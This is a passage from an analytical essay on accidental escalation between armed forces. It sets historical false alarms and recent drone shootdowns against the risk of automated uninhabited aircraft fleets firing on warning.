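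The comparison also fails because caution is more likely to calm a confrontation between fleets than a market crash. A trading firm that stops buying out of caution can make a crash worse, because the remaining sellers have fewer buyers and prices fall faster. An air force whose jets hold fire removes a threat and gives the other side one less thing to react to, which would usually shorten the chain of reactions. The exception is an opponent who is waiting for a chance to attack and sees restraint as an opportunity.

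The crash is therefore good evidence that sound programs can form a harmful loop within minutes, but it doesn't indicate how often fleets would do so. It also doesn't show that officers would let software in such a loop fire missiles, since trading firms, unlike air forces, make their money by letting software act without human approval.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The American sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation for such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In his terms, a system is complex if its parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another so quickly that there is little time or slack to stop a failure from spreading. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because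 they come from the way a system is built, even if they happen only once in decades.

Two armed fleets on alert fit the description well. The combined system is complex because each side's software responds to a program its designers have never seen, and it is tightly coupled because missile flight times are short. Perrow also warned that added safety devices can create new interactions. For example, a second sensor that shares a fault with the first can make a false alarm more convincing, as the second Patriot battery did.

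Perrow's theory does not predict how often accidents happen, so it cannot be used to estimate how many crises two fleets would get through before an accidental clash. It is also easy to apply too widely. Hawley shows that testers already knew about the kind of misclassification that led to the Tornado shooting, and the Army could have trained its crews to expect it. The shooting still resembles a normal accident, because a power failure, missing codes and delayed equipment happened to combine. Perrow himself distinguished these more ordinary accidents from those that nobody could have foreseen.

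Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, concluded that good organisation can make a complex and tightly coupled system much safer than Perrow expected. They studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few serious accidents, and one of their main examples was the American aircraft carrier. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes crews who train constantly, check each other's work and learn from small mistakes. Even the most junior sailor on deck is allowed to stop flight operations if they see a danger.

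The Gettysburg was escorting a carrier when it shot down the F/A-18. The Navy blamed too little joint training and too little intervention by colleagues, both habits the Berkeley researchers had admired. That explanation supports their view of what makes an organisation safe, but the incident also shows that a navy known for those habits can lose them. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, compared the two theories using American nuclear weapons accidents and warning errors and found more support for Perrow.

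High-reliability theory is most useful for reducing mistakes inside one fleet. An air force could rehearse false alarms every week, report near misses without punishing anyone and let any operator suspend permission to fire. Better training could reduce the number of mistaken first shots, but the air force could not rehearse with its opponent. After a mistaken shot, the outcome would also depend on the opponent, whose habits the air force cannot inspect or correct.

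## Historical false alarms and unintended escalation

For more than a century, armed forces have alarmed one another by accident and fired at enemies who were not there, so there is some record of how opponents respond. None of these cases involved uninhabited combat aircraft, and in most of them people had minutes, hours or days to think.

### Two fleets that fired at phantoms

In October 1904 a Russian fleet under Admiral Zinovy Rozhestvensky left the Baltic to fight Japan. Russian agents had repeatedly warned him that torpedo boats might attack on the way, but he could not verify the warnings. According to the report of the international commission that later investigated, forwarded in *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State* (Choate, 1905), the transport Kamchatka had fallen behind with engine damage. On the evening of 21 October it met a Swedish ship and some other vessels, fired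 on them and radioed that torpedo boats were attacking it from all sides. The admiral calculated that these boats could reach his own division at about 1 a.m. and told his ships to watch for them.

At about that hour, lookouts on the flagship saw a green rocket and then an unlit vessel about 3.5 kilometres away that seemed to be heading straight for them. The rocket was a signal from the leader of a British trawler fleet on the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, telling his boats which way to fish. Rozhestvensky ordered his ships to fire. When a searchlight showed that one vessel was a trawler, he signalled the squadron not to fire on trawlers, but the shooting went on for 10 to 12 minutes. He also used a searchlight beam to mark targets, and every ship was sweeping the sea with its own. The Russians killed two fishermen, wounded six and sank a trawler. They also hit their own cruiser Aurora,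 which the commissioners thought might have been the target of the first shots.

Standing orders allowed the officer of the watch on each ship to open fire without permission if torpedo boats were clearly attacking from ahead. This delegated authority did not start the shooting, because the admiral gave the order himself. Another Russian admiral, Fölkersam, had passed the same trawlers shortly before. He lit up the nearest ones at close range, saw that they were harmless and sailed on. The flagship received no report of what he had found, although the Kamchatka's false alarm had reached it by radio within the hour. An air force could avoid such a gap by having its aircraft share identifications of harmless objects as quickly as they share warnings.

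Britain was Japan's ally, and British newspapers demanded a response. Britain and Russia instead agreed to an inquiry, which the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case* summarises, and Russia paid compensation. The trawlers were unarmed, so the incident could not become a battle before diplomats intervened.

Sixty years later, two American destroyers fought a similar battle against radar echoes. North Vietnamese torpedo boats had attacked the destroyer Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin on 2 August 1964. On 4 August the Maddox was back with a second destroyer, the Turner Joy. According to Hanyok's *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a history written inside the US National Security Agency (NSA), an American listening post intercepted an order telling three North Vietnamese boats to prepare for "military operations" and interpreted it as a plan to attack the destroyers.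 North Vietnam's navy was in fact salvaging two boats damaged on 2 August.

At 9.34 p.m. the Maddox's radar showed a contact 9 kilometres away, approaching at nearly 40 knots. Three minutes later it seemed to turn, and officers concluded that it had launched a torpedo. Both destroyers began evasive turns. Whenever one of them changed course, sonar operators mistook the noise of its propellers reflecting off its rudder for another torpedo, and the ships turned again. By 11.35 p.m. the Turner Joy had fired more than 300 rounds and the ships had manoeuvred to avoid over two dozen reported torpedoes, none of which existed. The ships' own manoeuvres kept this feedback loop going without an opponent. When two groups of aircraft face each other, a similar loop could arise within one group in addition to the loop between them, for instance if a jet's sensors classified the decoy flares of the jet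 beside it as missile launches.

Captain John Herrick, the commander on the scene, reported his doubts within an hour after the action ended and proposed searching for wreckage in the morning. President Lyndon Johnson approved air strikes on North Vietnam less than two and a half hours after the action ended. About half an hour later, the NSA issued a translation of what looked like a North Vietnamese report of the battle, and officials treated it as proof. According to Hanyok, somebody had merged two separate messages into that translation. Late that afternoon, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed five reasons to believe the attack had happened, two of which came from the translation. The Patriot crews of 2003 made a similar mistake by treating reports from two batteries with the same equipment as independent. American aircraft took off for the strikes about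 11 hours after the destroyers had stopped firing.

A few people still defend the original account of an attack in the Gulf of Tonkin. An article in Proceedings (2010), an American naval magazine, cites two pilots who saw gun flashes on the water, but the Turner Joy's guns could have produced them, and another pilot overhead, James Stockdale, saw no boats. Even NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), an agency official's rebuttal of Hanyok, found the case against an attack convincing. It disputed his charge that NSA staff had given the White House only the intercepts that supported an attack. Hanyok replied in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006).

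Of the cases here, this one comes closest to a false alarm that led to real fighting, despite eleven hours in which to check and a sceptical commander. But Johnson was campaigning against an opponent who accused him of weakness, and he had wanted Congress to give him a free hand in Southeast Asia, which it did three days later. Extra time reduces the danger only if leaders want to use it to check, and a president who was reluctant to strike would probably have waited for daylight.

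### The mobilisations of July 1914

Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914, a month after a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Russia, Serbia's protector, called up part of its army the next day. On 30 July the Tsar ordered a general mobilisation, in which reservists join their units and trains carry them to the frontiers. Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stop, then mobilised and declared war on 1 August. By 4 August Germany had also declared war on France and invaded Belgium, and Britain had joined the war.

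In 1914, mobilisation meant different things in different countries. Russian and French troops could assemble and then wait, and the French government kept its forces about 10 kilometres back from the German border so that a stray patrol could not start a fight. The German plan allowed no such wait, because troops had to seize the Belgian railway centre of Liège within days if Germany was to defeat France before Russia was ready. Germany's reaction to the alarm was therefore an attack. Similarly, a jet can turn away from a suspected missile and turn back a minute later, but if it fires on warning, it has already attacked.

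Historians disagree about whether these plans forced governments into war. In *War by Timetable* (1969), A. J. P. Taylor argued that railway schedules drew in leaders who had hoped to avoid it. Fritz Fischer had argued in 1961 that Germany's leaders knowingly risked a general war to gain power in Europe. Marc Trachtenberg examined the decisions day by day in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990) and concluded that the leaders in both Berlin and St Petersburg understood how likely a Russian general mobilisation was to bring war. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark divides the responsibility among several governments.

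On 29 July 1914 the Tsar cancelled a first order for general mobilisation after a friendly telegram from the German emperor, Wilhelm II, so a ruler could still stop the process, if only for a day. On 1 August Wilhelm misread a message from London as meaning that France might stay neutral, and he wanted to send the whole army east against Russia. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that nobody could improvise such a move. Wilhelm did halt the advance into Luxembourg, but his order came too late to stop a small German unit from crossing the border and seizing a railway station. More soldiers then arrived by car and told the unit there had been a mistake.

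Trachtenberg's reading fits the events of 1914 better than Taylor's. The plans spread an eastern war to the west and left diplomats only hours to work in, but the men who set those plans in motion had accepted the risk of war. The case is therefore good evidence that reactions planned in advance can widen a conflict, but much weaker evidence that they can start a war no government was prepared to accept.

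### The U-2 over Chukotka

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, the American pilot Charles Maultsby flew a U-2 spy plane near the North Pole to collect traces of Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights kept him from navigating by the stars, and at about noon Washington time he strayed over Chukotka, in the far east of the Soviet Union. *The Soviet Plan to Destroy Guantanamo* (National Security Archive, 2008) reconstructs the flight from declassified charts and draws on research by the journalist Michael Dobbs.

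Soviet MiG fighters took off from one base as the U-2 approached and from another about half an hour later, but could not shoot it down. The Americans sent up two F-102 fighters from Alaska to escort the pilot home and intercept the MiGs. Both carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. According to ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war*, these had replaced the squadron's conventional missiles that week as a precaution, when the alert level rose because of Cuba. Scott Sagan, who studied the incident, concluded that little besides the F-102 pilots' own discipline would have prevented them from firing.

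American eavesdroppers were intercepting the Soviet air-defence reports and knew where Maultsby was, but telling him would have revealed a closely guarded secret. Navigators instead told him to turn left until he could see the constellation Orion off his right wingtip. He ran out of fuel as he left Soviet airspace and glided back to Alaska.

McNamara learned of the problem at 1.41 p.m., after Maultsby had left Soviet airspace, and told President John F. Kennedy four minutes later. An Air Force general later claimed that McNamara had run out of a meeting shouting that this meant war and that the president had to get on the hotline to Moscow, but the hotline did not exist until the following year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained the next day that his forces could easily have mistaken the aircraft for a nuclear bomber.

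The encounter ended because the MiGs could not bring down the U-2 and the two sides' fighters never met. Leaders in Washington played no part in ending it. An uninhabited jet that lost its control link and crossed a border could set off the same sequence, and it would probably fly low enough for the other side's fighters to reach it.

### Wrong warnings of missile attack

Radars and satellites used to detect nuclear missiles have produced false alarms from the start. In October 1960, an American radar in Greenland registered the rising moon as dozens of Soviet missiles, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. The best-documented errors occurred in 1979 and 1980 at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian headquarters that analysed and relayed the warnings.

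On 9 November 1979 displays at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers, showed a large Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which the president was meant to command a nuclear war took off without him. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that within minutes officers checked the raw satellite data and the radars and found no sign of missiles.

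Documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) suggest that test software simulating an attack somehow got into the live display, although PBS repeats the familiar story that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD could not reproduce the failure. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* records that NORAD later built a separate site for testing software.

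Accounts also differ about what NORAD concluded. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to determine that no attack was under way. The National Security Archive reported in a 2020 headline that NORAD had reached the opposite conclusion after the same eight minutes. The first version fits better with what happened next. An attack that still looked real should have led to a "missile attack conference", the emergency call that brings in the president, but a Senate inquiry found in 1980 that no such call had ever taken place.

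That inquiry, Hart and Goldwater's *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), followed two further alarms. At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and soon afterwards 200, while NORAD's own screens showed none. Within two minutes, bomber crews had orders to go to their aircraft and start the engines, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter.

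The fault was in equipment that relayed NORAD's results to the other headquarters. To test the lines, it constantly sent messages reporting zero missiles, and it had begun replacing some of the zeros with twos. Officers recognised the error because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, and the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between command posts. The alert lasted 33 minutes. The fault returned on 6 June, while engineers were trying to reproduce it, and crews started their engines again.

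A duty officer at the Pentagon tried to settle the first of these alarms by calling a "threat assessment conference", so that everyone would hear that there was no attack. But standing procedures also required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff whenever such a conference was called. It took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat.

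In the version that the former CIA director Robert Gates published, one of these alarms led an aide to telephone Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. and report first 250 and then 2,200 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when the aide rang again to say it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive placed the call in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because the alarm that night began at 2.26 and the false counts included 200 and 2,020. If so, duty officers suspected an error from the beginning, but, as in the Gulf of Tonkin, the alarm moved up the chain of command faster than the doubts about it, which had not reached Brzezinski.

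Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Three weeks earlier the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with the United States were very bad. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he did not expect a real attack to begin with only five missiles and did not trust the new satellites. Ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, detected nothing. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had probably looked like rocket flames.

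Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and Pavel Podvig, a historian of Russia's nuclear forces, has argued that several more steps separated a satellite alarm from a launch order. Petrov's judgement mattered because it shaped what his superiors believed during the alarm, but popular accounts often go further and credit him with preventing a nuclear war single-handedly.

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the crews of the early-warning radars, who saw something that resembled a missile from an American submarine. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket was flying away from Russia and fell near Spitsbergen after about 24 minutes. Relations were good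 and Russian officers were looking at a single rocket, so it is probably an exaggeration to rank this among the closest approaches to nuclear war, as many lists of near-disasters do.

| Case | Minutes available | What broke the chain, or failed to |
|---|---|---|
| Dogger Bank, 1904 | A few before the first shot | Ceasefire after 10–12 minutes, then an inquiry |
| July 1914 | 720 in Germany's ultimatum to Russia | Nothing |
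| Chukotka, 1962 | About 75 | The MiGs could not bring down the U-2, and the two sides' fighters never met |
| Gulf of Tonkin, 1964 | About 660 between the last shots and the air strikes | Nothing, despite the commander's doubts |
| NORAD, 1979 and 1980 | Up to 30 for land-based missiles, about 5–10 for submarine missiles | Officers compared the displays with satellites and radars |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Up to 30 | Petrov's doubts, and radars that detected nothing |
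| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Perhaps 10 | The rocket's path led away from Russia |

The minutes given for the missile warnings are approximate flight times, so leaders would have had less time than that to decide. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) gives an example from October 1979, when a radar mistook a falling piece of a rocket for a missile launched off Oregon. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

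### Bracken's coupled alerts

The American strategist Paul Bracken thought single errors like these were not the main danger. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), he argued that in peacetime, other sensors and sceptical officers usually catch an error in one sensor. In a crisis, however, both sides put their forces on alert, and each side's warning system monitors the other's alert.

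Suppose American bombers move to scattered airfields to survive a surprise attack. Soviet listening posts detect the movement, and Soviet commanders prepare their missiles in case of an attack. American satellites then detect activity at the missile bases, which seems to justify the dispersal and prompts another precaution. Each step is defensive and follows a standing procedure, but in effect the two warning systems have become one system that neither government controls. Bracken compared this with the mobilisations of 1914.

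He also described how unrelated events can look like one plan when people expect an attack. During the Suez crisis in November 1956, American commanders received reports of unidentified aircraft over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and Soviet warships moving through the Turkish straits. The aircraft over Turkey were a flock of swans. The reported hundred fighters were a much smaller escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had come down because of mechanical trouble, and the ships were on a routine exercise.

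Bracken's argument resembles Schelling's spiral of reciprocal fear, except that each side reacts to the other's visible preparations as well as to its estimate of the other's fear. In terms of the earlier calculation, he expected *m*, the average number of reactions that each reaction provokes, to rise as both sides went on alert.

The alarms of 1979 and 1980 are a partial test of whether one side's reaction to a false alarm triggers a reaction from the other. The Americans launched fighters and command aircraft and started bomber engines, all of which Soviet intelligence might have noticed. No Soviet counter-alert is known. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter about the November 1979 alarm on 14 November, three days after press reports of it. The National Security Archive considers it unclear whether Soviet intelligence had detected the alarm before then. In 1980 journalists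 asked whether another false alarm might start a "chain reaction" between the two systems. An American official replied that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

This suggests that the coupling was weak in peacetime, as Bracken expected. The encounter over Chukotka is better evidence for his view, because an alert prompted by the crisis over Cuba had put nuclear missiles on the fighters that responded to a navigation error thousands of kilometres away. Still, both sides only sent up fighters, and the exchange went no further.

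Two fleets of uninhabited aircraft 30 kilometres apart would be much more tightly coupled than American and Soviet forces were. Soviet officers had to infer an American alert from radio traffic and other scattered signs, which could take hours. A jet can detect another jet's turn or change of radar mode within seconds, and its software can respond without waiting for an intelligence report.

### How rare preemptive wars are

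Few wars between states have started mainly because the attacker feared being attacked first, according to *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) by the American political scientist Dan Reiter. He counted a war as preemptive if the attacker struck mainly because it expected an attack on itself very soon. Of nearly 70 wars between states since 1816, he found three that fitted: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He argued that even in these three, the attackers had other motives.

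Reiter's explanation is largely political. A state that attacks first looks like the aggressor and may lose its allies. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's leaders knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, and their air force was preparing to strike first. Prime Minister Golda Meir decided against a first strike, mainly because she feared losing American support. She accepted a military disadvantage that a program designed only to save aircraft would have avoided by attacking first.

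The finding that about 4 per cent of wars, three in nearly 70, were preemptive is strong evidence against any claim that short warning usually leads to war. One of those three wars, however, killed millions of people. A list of wars also cannot show how often governments had the chance to preempt and chose not to, so it does not give the risk in a particular crisis.

The 1967 war also closely matches the definition of crisis instability. Egypt had parked much of its air force in the open within easy reach of Israeli jets, and Israel destroyed most of it on the ground within a few hours. Historians still dispute whether Egypt was about to attack. Israel's cabinet had debated for weeks whether to attack, so the case supports the advice to shelter and disperse aircraft more than the idea that sensors start wars.

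Automation could also weaken the restraint that Reiter found. Meir could weigh American support against Israeli losses because she had several hours and the authority to decide. Two fleets could fire their missiles at each other before any minister had considered allied support. Reiter's evidence is more reassuring about the next stage, when governments would have to decide whether to escalate the clash to war.

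### What the peaceful endings prove

The false nuclear alarms all ended without war. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green write in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that no war of any kind is known to have started by accident, although unintended escalation has occurred. People who worry about automated fleets can reply that delay and human doubt kept the alarms from leading to war, and that automation would remove both.

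During the false alarm of 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command took less than two minutes to order bomber crews to start their engines and about half an hour to end the alert. Officers could take that long because starting an engine is reversible. If the standing order had been to launch missiles within two minutes, their doubts about the warning might have come too late. A fleet of uninhabited aircraft 30 kilometres from its opponent, with orders to fire on warning, would have half a minute to check whether the warning was real.

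Human doubt is not a reliable safeguard against false alarms. People doubted the warnings in 1980 and 1983, but they added to the alarm at the Dogger Bank, in the Gulf of Tonkin and aboard the Vincennes in 1988. Much of the doubt in 1980 came from comparing NORAD's messages with the raw sensor data, which software can do in a fraction of a second. NORAD later added programs that checked its outgoing messages, although Brown reported that a first automatic fix had failed within days. Petrov's reasoning in 1983 would be harder to automate, because he asked what an enemy could hope to achieve with five missiles. Designers could write a rule against reacting to very small attacks, but an enemy who learned of the rule could exploit it.

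Waiting sometimes did more than reasoning to expose a false alarm. Sagan found that on 28 October 1962 an American radar station reported that a missile from Cuba was about to explode near Tampa, Florida. A test tape and a passing satellite had confused the operators, and they knew the report was false when the predicted time passed without an explosion. An air force could copy a safeguard from Eisenhower's instructions that also relies on waiting to see whether an attack happens, by holding fire until a missile has destroyed one of its jets.

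The stakes were also higher in nuclear false alarms. An officer who believed one might help to kill millions, so he had good reason to check the warning carefully. A commander who expects to lose only machines may check less carefully, though he may also care less about losing them.

A record of false alarms that did not lead to war cannot show how close they came to causing one. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 occasions between January 1979 and June 1980 when officers conferred about a possible threat to North America. They also listed four alarms serious enough to bring in more senior officials. One of the four came from a real Soviet training launch. If each of the four had carried a one in ten risk of war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would still have been 66 per cent.

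Most of the alarms also came in calm periods. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that low tension made officers sceptical in November 1979. Sagan argues that the same errors could have ended worse if they had coincided with a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. The alarm of September 1983 came at a tense time and still ended without escalation, but it is one of very few cases from which to estimate the risk of a false alarm in a real confrontation.

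Secrecy also distorts the count. A six-second false alarm on 28 May 1980 did not become public until 2012. If other harmless alarms remain unknown, the risk from each alarm was lower than it looks, but if narrow escapes remain unknown, it was higher. The surviving record would also look peaceful even if the risk had been high, because a full-scale nuclear war might have left few historians to record its cause.

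If two fleets of uninhabited aircraft fought by mistake, people would survive to study the recordings, and other states could change their rules before the next crisis. Air forces could also learn from smaller incidents if they published them. In 1980, however, Defense Secretary Harold Brown promised President Carter that the Pentagon would be "brutally honest internally" and pursue its repairs with as little publicity as possible.

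## Uninhabited aircraft in real confrontations since 2019

Since 2019, states have repeatedly shot down or rammed each other's uninhabited aircraft outside open war, and India and Pakistan have attacked each other with large numbers of drones. Most of these aircraft were slow surveillance drones or one-way attack drones, so the incidents are better evidence of how governments respond to losing an uninhabited aircraft than of how armed uninhabited jets would react to each other.

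### A Global Hawk near Iran, June 2019

At 4.05 a.m. Iranian time on 20 June 2019, an Iranian surface-to-air missile destroyed an American RQ-4A Global Hawk, an unarmed high-altitude surveillance drone. American commanders said the drone had been in international airspace, 34 kilometres from the nearest point on the Iranian coast. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said it had entered Iranian airspace, and published coordinates and a map. The American secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, said the map was not credible.

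It is also unclear who ordered the shot. General Hossein Salami, whose Revolutionary Guards fired the missile, called the shootdown a clear message. President Donald Trump thought somebody "loose and stupid" had made a mistake, and Vice President Mike Pence doubted that Iran's top leaders had approved it, according to a chronology by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). Zarif said the drone had taken off almost four hours earlier and that Iran had sent it radio warnings. If so, the Iranians probably had much longer than half a minute to decide.

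Another Iranian general said his forces could have shot down an American P-8 patrol aircraft with 35 people on board but chose not to. If that is true, the drone was the more tempting target because it had no crew.

The next evening in Washington, roughly a day after the shooting, the United States was about to strike three Iranian sites. Trump said he stopped the attack ten minutes before it was due, after he asked how many people would die and a general told him about 150. He considered this disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone, and announced more sanctions instead. An official said aircraft were already in the air, which Trump denied.

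Trump also said that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference". This is unusually direct evidence because it comes from the man who made the decision. But he had other reasons for restraint. He suspected a mistake and had campaigned on ending "endless wars".

Less than a week after the downing, the US Air Force's chief of staff said that Global Hawk flights in the Gulf were continuing, Host reported in *US Air Force continues Global Hawk flights in Gulf following UAV downing*. According to the United States, Iran had already fired at an MQ-9 Reaper a week before the downing and missed, and had helped Yemen's Houthi movement shoot down another on 6 June.

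### A collision over the Black Sea, March 2023

On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted a U.S. Reaper drone about 30 miles (50 kilometres) off the Ukrainian coast. U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023) reports that the fighters flew in front of the drone and dumped fuel on it several times before one struck its propeller. U.S. forces then had to bring the drone down in the sea. The Pentagon said the harassment had lasted at least half an hour, according to Michigan Public's *Despite downed drone, U.S. says it will keep flying near Ukraine* (2023).

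Russia denied any contact and said the drone had crashed after a sharp manoeuvre. U.S. European Command's *Camera footage release from U.S. Air Force MQ-9 interaction with Russian SU-27* (2023) summarises the American video, which shows the propeller intact after one close pass and damaged after the next. This supports the American account but does not establish whether the pilot meant to hit the drone. General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, said the aggressive flying was intentional but that he did not know whether the collision was. He declined to call it an act of war, Good Morning America reported.

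The collision also cut the Reaper's camera feed for about 60 seconds, so its operators could not see what had happened to the aircraft. A missile can cover 30 kilometres in half that time. A Reaper can do little against a fighter, but an armed jet with permission to defend itself might have treated the collision as an attack.

The two defence ministers spoke the next day, for the first time since October. Russia's minister, Sergei Shoigu, blamed the Americans for ignoring flight restrictions that Russia had declared because of its war in Ukraine. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), his ministry warned that Russia would "respond in kind". His American counterpart, Lloyd Austin, said the flights would continue. The Associated Press wrote that the incident had brought the two countries closer to direct conflict than at any time since the 2022 invasion, but the United States did not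 retaliate with force.

An American general said that both aircraft had nearly crashed. If the Russian pilot had died, Russia would have lost a pilot while the United States lost only a machine, and the two governments might have judged a proportionate response very differently.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India and Pakistan were already fighting when they sent drones against each other. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India held Pakistan responsible and struck nine sites there on 7 May. Pakistan apparently shot down several Indian jets, and claimed six. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), an early reconstruction of the conflict, finds evidence for up to four. Drones and missiles crossed into the other side's airspace, but the report finds no evidence that crewed aircraft from either country did.

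The two governments disagree about who sent drones first. India said Pakistan attacked 15 places with drones and missiles on the night of 7–8 May. It also reported 300 to 400 drones at 36 locations. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis* places these on the following night. Pakistan denied sending any drones before 10 May. The Diplomat's *The First India-Pakistan Drone War* (2025) notes that India gave no concrete evidence for its figure, and calls a later claim of 413 drones in the state of Rajasthan alone unrealistic.

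The Stimson Center thinks Pakistan probably did attack, since videos and witness accounts show Indian guns and missiles firing on both nights. But its researcher found no photographs of drone wreckage from either morning. The firing shows only that Indian gunners believed drones were coming, just as American destroyer crews in the Gulf of Tonkin believed they were under torpedo attack. The Indian press reported that Pakistan used swarms of cheap drones to probe the defences, which is a more likely explanation than a wholly false alarm. Even so, the attack may have been smaller than India believed when it responded.

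India responded within hours, attacking air-defence radars with Israeli-made Harop and Harpy drones on the morning of 8 May. It described this as a response "in the same domain, with the same intensity". Because Pakistan had denied any attack of its own, its public saw the strikes as fresh aggression. Even Pakistanis who believed India may have objected to the choice of targets, which included Karachi and Lahore, the country's two largest cities. This fits the definition of inadvertent escalation, because India deliberately took a step that it considered proportionate but that Pakistan saw as more serious.

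The Harop drones could locate radars by their signals, so Pakistan had a reason not to fire its air-defence missiles. According to The Diplomat, Pakistan kept its missile batteries silent, set up decoy radars and used guns and jammers instead. It claimed to have stopped 29 of the 30 Harops in the first wave. A patrol of uninhabited jets might have a similar reason to hold fire, since launching a missile can give away an aircraft's position.

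Attacking radars is dangerous in a crisis. Dawn's *India’s ‘Israeli drone’ gamble* notes that armed forces traditionally reserve such missions for full-scale war. Each radar India destroyed made Pakistan easier to attack from the air, which could have given Pakistani commanders a reason to use their missiles sooner.

Both sides escalated on the night of 9–10 May. India struck at least 11 military sites, including an air base near Islamabad, and Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles. An Indian air marshal said that after "relentless attacks" by drones, India had decided to strike where it would hurt.

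The order of events that night is uncertain. At about 1.45 a.m. Pakistan's military spokesman announced that India had fired six missiles, all of which had landed on Indian soil. No evidence supports his claim. The Stimson Center suggests that Pakistan either wanted a pretext for its own missile attack or had misread real signs of an Indian one. India did hit the air base near Islamabad about 45 minutes after the announcement. If Pakistan misread the signs, it correctly judged that an attack was close despite getting every detail wrong, which shows how hard it can be to classify an alarm as true or false.

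American diplomacy played a large part in the ceasefire that ended the fighting on 10 May. Fewer than 200 people had died, possibly most of them in ground fighting in Kashmir rather than in the drone and missile strikes.

### Russian drones over Poland, September 2025

During a Russian raid on Ukraine on the night of 9–10 September 2025, Russian drones flew into Poland. The Polish foreign minister counted 19 violations (Sikorski 2025, *Statement by Deputy Prime Minister Sikorski on the violation of Polish airspace*). The War Zone reported that Polish media put the number of drones at more than 20. According to the Polish defence magazine MILMAG, the operational commander of the Polish armed forces ordered his forces to destroy those that might be dangerous. Polish and allied forces shot some down, and nobody was hurt. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Prime Minister Donald Tusk said this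 was the first time since the 2022 invasion that a NATO member had destroyed Russian military assets in the alliance's airspace.

Sikorski said that Russia had aimed the drones at Poland deliberately, and later that it had wanted to test NATO. Russia said it had not planned to attack targets in Poland, according to the German broadcaster DW. Belarus claimed that its forces had shot down some stray drones before they reached the border. Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* reported that NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called the incursion "reckless" whatever Russia had intended.

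In the Polish case, nineteen unrelated navigation failures in one night would be very unlikely, but this does not prove intent, because jamming can push many drones off course together. Similarly, a low sun could cause twenty aircraft to raise a false alarm at once.

Poland asked its allies for formal consultations, and NATO reported no change in its military posture. Russia did not retaliate for the lost drones, but this is weak evidence of restraint because they were one-way weapons.

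### Stray drones in the Baltic states, 2026

Many of the drones that entered Baltic airspace in 2026 were probably Ukrainian and bound for targets in Russia. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on NATO duty shot one down over Estonia. Latvia had detected it first, according to AFP's *NATO Jet Shoots Down Stray Ukrainian Drone In Estonia* (2026). Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said "we decided that we need to take it down" because of its trajectory, as quoted in the Associated Press's *Romanian jet shoots down what’s believed to have been a Ukrainian drone* (2026). Ukraine apologised about two hours later and blamed Russian jamming.

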